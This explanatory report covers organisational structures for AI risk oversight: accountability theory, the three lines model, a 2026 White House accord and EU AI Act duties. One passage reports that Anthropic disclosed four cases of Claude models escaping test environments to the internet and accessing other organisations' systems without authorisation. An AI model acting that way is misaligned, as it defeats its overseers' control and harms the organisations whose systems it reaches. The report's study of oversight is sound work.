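# Organisational structures for AI risk oversight and human accountability

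## What it means to oversee AI and to answer for it

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide who may approve a system, who watches it for harm, who can stop it and who answers if it does damage. Its oversight structure is the set of roles, committees, reporting lines and decision rights that determine this. The narrower term "human oversight" means that people monitor a system in use and can understand, override or stop it. A company can have someone watching every output and still have a poor oversight structure, for instance if that person reports to a manager who is free to ignore every warning.

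The problem takes different forms in three settings. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models, and their hardest decision is whether to release one. Deployers, such as a hospital with diagnostic software or a bank with a credit model, use AI in their own work and often buy it from a vendor. They know their patients or customers well but may know little about how the vendor trained the model. Government agencies are mostly deployers too, but they exercise public authority over people who cannot choose another provider, and they must explain their actions to parliaments, courts and public auditors.

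### Cause, responsibility, liability and accountability

People use the word "responsible" for at least four different relations between a person and an outcome. The differences are easy to see in the April 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) examined the blowout as a case of organisational failure.

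A person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without their action or inaction. Many people caused the BP oil spill in this sense. Engineers chose riskier pipes and casings than BP's own standards required, managers approved the choice, and supervisors ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail. This test identifies contributors, but it does not rank them or take into account whose job it was to prevent a blowout.

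Responsibility for a task is a duty that comes with a role, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling, had the task of making sure that companies drilled safely. Its officials did not operate the well, but Thompson thinks they may be as responsible for the Deepwater Horizon disaster as many people at BP, because they granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations.

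Liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or undergo punishment. It does not always depend on fault. The US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims while investigators and courts were still working out which companies and individuals had failed. But liability requires someone the law can compel or punish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI system has no legal personhood, so any liability for what it does has to fall on a person or a company.

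Accountability differs from all of these because it is always owed to somebody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union, Bovens (2007) wanted a definition narrow enough to check, because the word had come to mean almost any kind of good government. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist; in a company it might be the board.

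Organisations most easily leave out the consequences. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not come from the forum. For example, ombudsmen usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

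This definition excludes transparency and control in general, both of which are often mistaken for accountability. A developer that publishes a long document about its model's dangers has been transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the document and act on a bad answer. Orders, budgets and rules control what people do without requiring them to justify it, whereas accountability works after the fact. Accountability can also help control behaviour, since people who expect hard questions tend to change what they do beforehand.

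### Why AI strains the relation

Long before AI, large organisations made it hard to identify who should answer for a decision. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Committees draft, other departments amend, and the people who started a practice have often left by the time it fails.

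Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond to a failure. It can hold the organisation to account, which spares it the work of identifying the individuals responsible. Thompson objects that a forum that stops there treats all members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all. It can hold the person at the top to account, though that person may have had little to do with the failure. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest strategy and requires good records of who decided what.

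AI increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome, and many of them work for other organisations. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a partly automated car. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems, a third develops the machine learning, and data from other drivers alter how the car behaves. Public bodies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license the driver. After a crash, each of them can blame the others, sometimes with good reason. The same thing happens less visibly in public administration. Much of the discretion that caseworkers once used in dealing with citizens has moved to the programmers and data analysts who turn legislation into software, and who often work for private suppliers. Contractors for some US states could not or would not explain why their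 systems had misallocated welfare benefits.

The technology creates a further difficulty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the widely accepted condition that we can justly hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and were able to choose what to do. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes on responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

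A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because neither party can know what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, even by inspecting the software, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical connection strengths rather than as rules a person can read and check. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to learn. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control over a harm to be justly held responsible for it.

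Part of this argument also applies to a system that stops learning before release, because its makers still did not write its rules and cannot simply read them. But they can test the version they will ship, which Matthias's lift manufacturer could not do.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described one gap out of four, the one that concerns blame.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
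|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | A crash with an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to a forum | An agency that bases decisions on a private company's system |
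| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

Only some of the causes of these gaps are technical. Trade secrecy, outsourcing, poor training and pressure from superiors also contribute, so a more explainable model would only partly close the gaps. In their example, soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they have to obey international law and still break it because they were poorly trained or could not resist pressure from above, and better software would not fix either problem. Unlike the other three gaps, the active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, which gives an organisation time to address it.

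### Assigning duties in advance

Several philosophers doubt that the gap is as serious as Matthias thought. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anybody being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. This is a fair objection, but people can work out what those precautions should be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. We should worry about whether people build these machines to an acceptable level of risk.

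Thompson's version of this reply is the most useful for anyone who has to set up an organisation. The organisation names particular people in advance to watch for structural defects and holds them to account for doing so, rather than searching for culprits after a disaster. If they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson adds that this takes new offices, not just a new line in existing job descriptions, even though new offices involve still more people. The holders of these offices also need real authority, or they will be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

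Thompson also holds that ignorance of a specific mistake does not excuse executives who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. This answers much of Matthias's case. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and that is designed to err towards false alarms. Nobody can predict which healthy patients will get a frightening result, but everyone involved knows that some will, so a clinic can make a named person responsible for arranging a second test.

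Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, extend the reply to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions without asking permission at each step. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and gradually cuts a student off from supervision by declining one meeting after another. No single refusal looks wrong, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The leader's duty is therefore to decide in advance the agent's purposes, its limits and when it must ask a human, then to inspect the pattern of its actions and revise the instructions.

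If harm still occurs, the leader owes the student an explanation even if the leader did nothing wrong, because the leader had an earlier chance to take precautions. The leader may still avoid blame by showing that the refusals were justified or that the flaw in the instructions was an excusable oversight. If the instructions were sound and the software failed to follow them, the provider must answer for the harm. Providers also have a duty to ship a system that people can oversee, and deployers have a duty to appoint a competent overseer. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who must pay compensation. They also concede that an organisation could write the instructions and file the inspection records without changing anything, which they call oversight theatre.

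The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends assigning duties in advance through a matrix that names an owner for each task, including data, validation, approval for deployment, operation, audit, incident response and redress for users. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that controls should increase with what the system can do. A system that only reads data needs few controls, but one that can change the settings of a simulation and submit the run needs preventive controls and good records, because otherwise the organisation becomes liable only after the damage is done.

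Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some systems no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can work. They model people and AI agents acting together and set four conditions for allotting responsibility: nobody bears any without having contributed to the outcome; nobody bears more than they could have foreseen; somebody bears a non-trivial share for every type of outcome; and the shares account for the whole. They measure each AI agent's autonomy as the product of two quantities, how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Within this model, they prove that no scheme can meet all four conditions once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold and people and agents influence one another in a loop. More auditing or transparency does not help at that level of autonomy.

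The theorem is a good reason not to rely solely on naming one person to answer for many interacting agents. It has less force against duties assigned in advance. It assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity and that each party's share is limited by what that party could foresee, whereas Baum and colleagues hold that a provider and a deployer can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves favour spreading accountability across several parties, much as courts can hold several defendants liable for one injury. An organisation also usually has some choice about how much autonomy it gives its agents, and whoever makes that choice can be asked to justify it.

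### Knowledge and independence

Thompson argues that overseers must be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and knowledgeable, so that they can recognise trouble before it causes harm. These two requirements tend to conflict. "Knowing more may require depending more," Thompson writes, because much of the relevant knowledge comes from working inside the organisation and having friends there who share information.

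Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had the knowledge they needed but lacked independence. Their analysts could see that nearly worthless securities were getting top ratings, but the banks that sold the securities also chose and paid the agencies. At Moody's, this business brought in nearly half of revenue in the year before the collapse. The Minerals Management Service had a conflicting mandate because it had to both promote drilling and make it safe.

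The people who know an AI system best are usually those who built it, and they and their employer usually gain when it ships. Outside evaluators and regulators have less to gain, but they see less and often depend on the developer for access. A deployer has a similar problem with its vendor, which understands the product but wants to sell it, while the deployer's own risk staff may never have seen how it works. An agency that has handed its technical work to a supplier may have nobody left who can tell whether the supplier's explanation is sound.

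Some arrangements ease this tension, though none removes it. One is to separate conflicting tasks, as the US government did after the oil spill when it split the drilling agency into three. The three lines model applies the same idea within a single organisation, where one group runs an activity, another sets its limits and a third audits both groups. Separation only partly helps, because experts on an industry tend to come from it and share its outlook. Thompson therefore also favours adding people with a different outlook, such as a council of citizens affected by drilling.

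Each added layer of oversight raises the question of who oversees the overseers. Thompson's answer is to give the higher body a different job instead of having it repeat the work of the body below. In 2010 the US Senate adopted a proposal of this kind for credit ratings, although Congress dropped it from the final law. Banks would still have paid for their ratings, but an independent board would have chosen the rating agency based on its competence and past performance. The board would have left the rating of securities to the agencies and only stopped banks from shopping around for the ratings they wanted.

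## Dividing the work between builders, risk staff and auditors

The three lines model is the most common way to give each layer of oversight a different job. Most organisations that use it follow versions published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, which last revised the model in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could fill each role.

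### The three lines model

The Institute's model has four actors. The governing body, usually a board of directors, answers to shareholders and others for overseeing the organisation. Management pursues the organisation's goals and deals with the risks. Internal audit examines management's work and reports to the board. External assurance providers, such as audit firms, carry out similar checks from outside the organisation.

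First-line staff provide the product and manage the risks it creates. Second-line staff, such as risk managers and compliance officers, give the first line expert help, but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit.

The first two lines are both part of management, which limits what the second line can do. A risk manager can challenge a product manager, but both usually work for the same chief executive, who may side with the product manager. Internal auditors, the third line, are the only ones who do not answer to management for their findings.

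The model's origins are unclear, but Schuett thinks it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, though this probably overstates how common it was because the figure excludes people who did not know the model. In 2021, 88% of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisation followed it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions.

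AI companies were an exception. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines model, although the big companies had internal audit departments.

### How an AI company could fill the roles

Schuett's sample organisation chart gives three senior people separate routes to the board.

| Person | Line | Main task | Route to the board |
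|---|---|---|---|
| Research head, such as the head of alignment | First | Finds, estimates and reduces the risks of the team's own work | Through the chief scientific officer and chief executive |
| Chief risk officer | Second | Answers for the company's risk management process and challenges how the builders apply it | To the chief executive, and also to the board's risk committee |
| Chief audit executive | Third | Checks whether the builders and the risk staff are doing their jobs effectively | Directly to the board's audit committee |

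The head of alignment, whose team tries to make models behave as intended, counts as a builder because the team's methods go into the product. The team's members have a stake in those methods working, so somebody else needs to check them.

Suppose a new model might help people break into computer systems. The research head has the model tested for this ability, estimates the danger and chooses safeguards, such as filters or restricted access. The chief risk officer asks whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the two disagree, the risk officer can take the matter to the risk committee. The auditors later examine the records to see whether the company ran the tests it had committed to in its safety framework, and whether the risk staff's objections changed anything.

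Schuett would give the lowest level of responsibility to the senior researchers who lead individual projects at smaller laboratories, and to the managers in charge of individual AI products at big technology companies. Above them, one executive should have ultimate responsibility for AI risk, because splitting that responsibility between several executives can dilute it.

Whether a department belongs to the first or second line depends on its powers. Lawyers who only write opinions for a product team belong to the second line, but those who can make decisions and have to ensure that the company complies with the law belong to the first. Schuett would generally avoid giving second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since these rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A large company could instead expand the role of its existing risk team, which usually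 worries more about lawsuits and reputation than about harm to society.

For the third line, a big company can assign some of its existing auditors to AI, while a laboratory without internal audit has to create a team or give the task to at least one person. Schuett prefers having internal auditors to relying on outside auditors alone, because internal auditors know the company better, can see confidential research and are there all year. The board's non-executive directors need the internal auditors' help because they work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

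Schuett expects this division to reveal risks that nobody is managing, for example because two teams each believe the other is responsible. It should also expose practices that look good on paper but do not work. These benefits are plausible, but Schuett concedes that the case for them is theoretical. Public databases record severe AI incidents, but nobody knows how many arose from gaps between teams.

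The three lines model does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who makes the final decision to release a system. It also covers only a single organisation, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software can staff all three lines and still be unable to examine how the vendor trained the software.

### What went wrong in banking

Banks have had the most experience with the three lines, and some of the harshest criticism comes from the banking sector. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after a series of scandals, concluded that the system had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

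Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, identified four weaknesses:

- Banks rewarded first-line staff for profits more than for reducing risk.
- Second-line staff worked so closely with profit-seekers that they could come to share their appetite for risk.
- The same staff often lacked the skill to challenge what the first line did.
- Internal audit depended on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors, which was sometimes inadequate.

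Their remedy was a fourth line of external auditors and supervisory authorities, the public bodies that oversee banks. Both would work closely with internal audit. The proposal gives outsiders regular information about the bank and gives internal auditors an ally whom management cannot dismiss. It does less to address pay or the skills of the risk staff.

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) put the worry about false security more bluntly in *Three Lines of Defence*: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In an earlier study, Zhivitskaya described a related problem, in which risk staff do not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Others object that the extra layers are slow and expensive.

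Even so, Davies and Zhivitskaya defend the model as the most carefully worked out system of its kind. They argue that adding more lines would overcomplicate it and that neither firms nor regulators want to restructure. Schuett accepts the individual criticisms but does not think they discredit the model as a whole, because organisations have improved it over the years and past failures may reflect poor implementation.

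This last reply is reasonable but makes the model hard to test. If every scandal is blamed on bad implementation, no record could show that the model does not work. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. But the survey was small and measured perceptions.

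The skills problem is likely to be worse in AI than in banking. A bank's risk staff can learn to value a loan book without having made a loan, and they have decades of losses to study. In AI, a new model's builders are often the people best able to judge whether it is dangerous, and the evidence may be only weeks old. An AI company that wants a real second line therefore has to hire risk staff who could have worked as builders, and pay them accordingly.

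### Models with a wider view

Several other models cover areas that the three lines leave out, such as laws, engineering practice and the flow of information, but they are less precise about who reports to whom.

Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) proposed the hourglass model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. The wide top is the organisation's environment, which includes laws, ethical guidelines and pressure from customers and the public. The narrow middle is the organisation, which has to turn these demands into a strategy and values. The wide bottom is the AI system, where staff carry out tasks throughout the system's life, such as managing data, assessing impacts, assigning an owner and checking compliance.

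The hourglass model helps trace a legal duty to the person who must act on it. If a law requires that people can contest a decision, somebody must choose a policy for appeals and somebody else must build the appeals function into the product. But the model does not separate the people who do this work from those who check it, so a company could assign every task on the list to one product team.

Ben Shneiderman's *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020) groups fifteen recommendations by who can act on them. Software teams keep audit trails, test for bias and design interfaces that users can understand. Managers create a safety culture through hiring, training, internal review boards and reports of failures and near misses. Outside the organisation, regulators, accounting firms, insurers, professional bodies and campaign groups provide independent oversight.

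Shneiderman's outer level is broader than the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed for banks. It includes insurers, for instance, which can charge a careless company more without having any authority over it. Its weakness is that these outsiders do not form a chain of command. If a review board inside the company ignores a near miss, the scheme does not specify which outsiders should find out or what they must do.

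In *Responsible artificial intelligence governance*, a review of research on the subject, Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy (2025) group governance practices into three kinds. Structural practices set out who holds each role and who may make each decision. Procedural practices are the steps people follow, such as risk assessments and monitoring. Relational practices help people from different departments understand one another, for example through training and regular contact with those the system affects.

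The last category covers something most organisation charts leave out. A chief risk officer may have full authority to question a research head and still fail because the two do not share a technical vocabulary. But the framework is a classification, so it helps more with finding what is missing than with deciding how much authority to give the risk officer.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Control runs through a hierarchy, which can extend from legislators and regulators through company managers to operators and the machine itself. Each level limits the behaviour of the level below and receives information about what is actually happening there. An accident occurs when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works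 as designed.

To control something safely, a person needs a goal, a means of acting, an accurate idea of its current state, and feedback to keep that idea accurate. Recent incidents at Anthropic show why the last two matter. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the company reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. An investigator using Leveson's approach would look beyond the model and the test engineer and ask what the staff believed about the network, which signal could have corrected them, and who above them should have insisted on that signal.

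Leveson's approach is the best of these for finding broken connections because it maps orders and feedback separately. But it takes much more work than setting up the three lines model, and the map does not by itself make anyone independent of the people they control.

### Joining innovation to oversight

The three lines model can make it look as if risk staff only hold up everyone else's work. The Institute of Internal Auditors tried to correct this in 2020 by dropping "of defence" from the model's name and stressing that the lines should help an organisation create value as well as protect it.

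Some recent models give the same person the job of promoting AI and managing its risks. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, required each federal agency to have a chief AI officer who would do both. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, agencies had to follow minimum practices such as testing before use and human oversight. The chief AI officer could waive a practice after making a written assessment.

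There is a good argument for making one officer responsible for both adopting AI and managing its risks, because an officer who answers only for harm, and not for delay, has little reason to approve anything. But combining the roles also creates the kind of conflicting mandate that the US offshore drilling regulator had before the BP oil spill. An officer who is judged on how quickly the agency adopts AI should not be the only person who can waive a safeguard. The arrangement is safer if someone outside the officer's chain of command reviews the waivers.

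Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to help organisations use AI agents with more confidence. Under the framework, organisations set limits before deployment on what an agent can do, make particular people accountable for it and add technical controls. End users also have some responsibility. The framework gives builders clear conditions for going ahead, but most of the duties fall on those who build and use the agent. An organisation would still need separate auditors to check whether these people carry out their duties.

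### Central, embedded and hub-and-spoke teams

An organisation also has to decide where its AI risk specialists sit. A central team works apart from the product groups, applies the same rules to all of them, and can compare products across the company. But it often learns of a project late, when changes are expensive, and its reviews can create delays that product groups try to avoid.

Embedded specialists, who work inside the product groups, hear about problems early and know the system well, but their manager usually wants to launch it. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the group developing generative AI products. Such a move can bring expertise closer to the work, but the people who raise concerns may then report to managers whose deadlines those concerns could delay.

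A hub-and-spoke arrangement combines the two. A central office, the hub, writes the rules and handles hard cases, while specialists in the product groups, the spokes, apply the rules and pass on problems. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021), by Natasha Crampton, then the company's chief responsible AI officer, describes such an arrangement. The hub included an Office of Responsible AI that set policy and a committee of researchers and engineers that advised on difficult questions. "Champions" in engineering and sales teams helped colleagues follow the policy.

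| Arrangement | Who usually manages the specialists | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Distance from product deadlines | Late and incomplete knowledge |
| Embedded | The head of the product group | Early and detailed knowledge | Pressure to approve |
| Hub-and-spoke | Both, in varying proportions | Local knowledge under common rules | Divided loyalties |

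Embedded specialists belong to the first of the three lines, whatever their job titles, because they help build the product under its manager. A central team can be a second line if it has the power to challenge. None of these arrangements replaces internal audit. For most organisations with more than a few AI systems, hub-and-spoke looks like the sensible choice, provided the hub helps decide the specialists' pay and promotion and they can contact the hub without asking their product manager. Without those protections, hub-and-spoke is hard to distinguish from an embedded team.

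### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to adopt a structure much like the three lines. Mascellino reports that President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

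The text is about a page long and commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
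3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they left open the possibility that governments might later turn the commitments into law. They set no dates in September. Those came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. Each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31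 January 2027.

The commitment on boards is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the committee may hold its first review without an audit report. The auditors may also start before the company has settled the standards they will audit against.

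The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". By Bovens's definition, the companies have agreed to answer to their own boards, which can impose consequences, but not to the government, because the task force can ask questions but the accord gives it no power to punish a bad answer. Public embarrassment is still possible, and it may matter to companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

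Prosecutors could put some indirect pressure on companies, although breaking the accord is not a crime. On the day of the December meeting, the US Department of Justice announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (*Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026). A company with weak controls might fare worse if prosecutors investigate it for a crime.

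The companies also have wide freedom to interpret their promises. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

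### Where the accord departs from the three lines

| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | No named manager has to answer for them |
| Internal checking team | Second or third line | The team both checks the controls and ensures repairs |
| External auditor or evaluator | External assurance, outside the three lines | No public supervisor stands behind the auditor |
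| Independent board committee | Governing body | One committee does work that Schuett divides between two |

The internal checking team is the hardest to place. Testing whether controls work as intended is typical of internal audit. The accord's wording also supports classing the team as internal audit. The board committee is to hear from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and no other layer provides for internal auditors.

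But the team must also ensure that the company fixes problems, and in December the White House described the team's job as monitoring model safety. Risk staff normally do these continuous tasks as part of management. An auditor can check whether managers have fixed a problem, but if the auditor directs the fix, the next audit will partly examine the auditor's own work.

Either reading leaves a gap in oversight. If the team is internal audit, the accord has no second line, so no one has the specific job of advising the builders and challenging their judgement before a problem shows up in an audit. If the team is a second line, the accord mentions internal auditors but doesn't require a company to have any. The external auditor would then be the only checker independent of management, and would have to rely on insiders for much of its information.

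A company can satisfy the accord and avoid the problem by splitting the task. Risk staff under a chief risk officer would monitor the controls and press managers to repair them, and a small internal audit team would test both the controls and the risk staff's work. If a company sets up only one team, the team's real position depends on who can dismiss its head, whether its members helped design the controls, and whether its reports reach the board committee before executives can change them. An outsider can ask about each of these.

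## Naming the people who answer for each system

A company can fill every role in the three lines model and still not know who answers for a particular chatbot or credit model. To find out, it has to go through its systems one at a time.

### From an inventory to a name

The work starts with an inventory, since nobody can look after a system the company does not know it has. Each entry should record what the system does, whom it affects, who supplied it, which version is running and what other systems rely on its output. The hard part is finding AI the company did not buy separately, such as a feature a vendor switched on in software the company already used.

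Banks have some practice at assigning this kind of responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of UK banks. Since May 2024 it has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to keep an inventory of models and make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

Each system then needs one risk owner. This should normally be the manager whose business uses the system, because that manager can decide not to use it and the engineer who maintains it usually cannot. A general-purpose chatbot may need several entries in the inventory, since drafting advertisements and screening job applicants carry different risks and belong to different managers. When an owner leaves, someone has to take over the entry so that the inventory doesn't list people who no longer work there.

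An executive above the owners settles disputes about who owns what and takes charge of any system nobody claims. Owners also need someone to refer a risk to when they cannot keep it within its limits. Two widely used standards make senior leaders responsible for these arrangements. WitnessAI, which sells AI governance software, notes that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework places responsibility for AI risk with executive leadership, and that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign roles and authority.

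The company should also write down who may approve a system's first use, extend it to new customers, accept a new version or switch it off. The authority to switch it off is easy to forget until someone needs it outside working hours. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes this authority in its guidance for developers, which builds on the US framework.

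Barrett and colleagues also give a rule for dividing risk tasks between companies. An organisation should take on a task if it has the information or ability to do something useful about the risk, or has much more of either than the others involved. For example, a vendor can test how an update changes its model in general, while the lender that uses the model tests how the update affects its own applicants, whom the vendor never sees.

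Finally, owners need the time, money and information to do the job. A sales manager who owns thirty systems on top of a full-time job does not have time to oversee them properly. A useful check is whether the owner can pay for a test without permission from the executive whose launch it might delay.

### Four responsibilities under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to prescribing an organisation chart. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The drafting chairs said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

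*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's full text. Under Commitment 8, companies divide the work of managing "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the AI models the Code covers, into four responsibilities. The Code then describes an arrangement that regulators will presume is adequate.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
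| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, monitoring it and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
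| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and, where appropriate, outside help |

Responsibility for each system closely follows the three lines model, so a head of product cannot leave responsibility for a dangerous launch to the chief risk officer. The board must check that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Small and medium-sized companies may use simpler arrangements, such as giving the oversight role to one board member.

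METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the document in which a company sets out these arrangements. Completing the template is easier than checking that the company follows it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers were paying for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates, but found little evidence of assurance about company-wide governance or about whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Assurance was therefore the least developed of the four responsibilities, at least in late 2025.

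The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The company would pay any fine, and the executive responsible for the risk would answer only to the company's board.

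### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents.

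Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must keep the records it generates automatically for at least six months. As WitnessAI points out, deployers keep these duties even when they buy the system from a vendor.

A deployer can become a provider without intending to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that modifies a general-purpose model may also become the provider of the modified version, though its commitments under the Code's transparency chapter cover only the modification. An inventory should therefore record the company's legal role for each system and prompt a review of that role after every major change.

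The provider of a finished product often depends on a model developer for information. Developers that sign the Code promise to answer a provider's requests for necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The promise covers companies that build systems on the model, so a hospital or lender that only uses the finished product has to get its answers from the provider.

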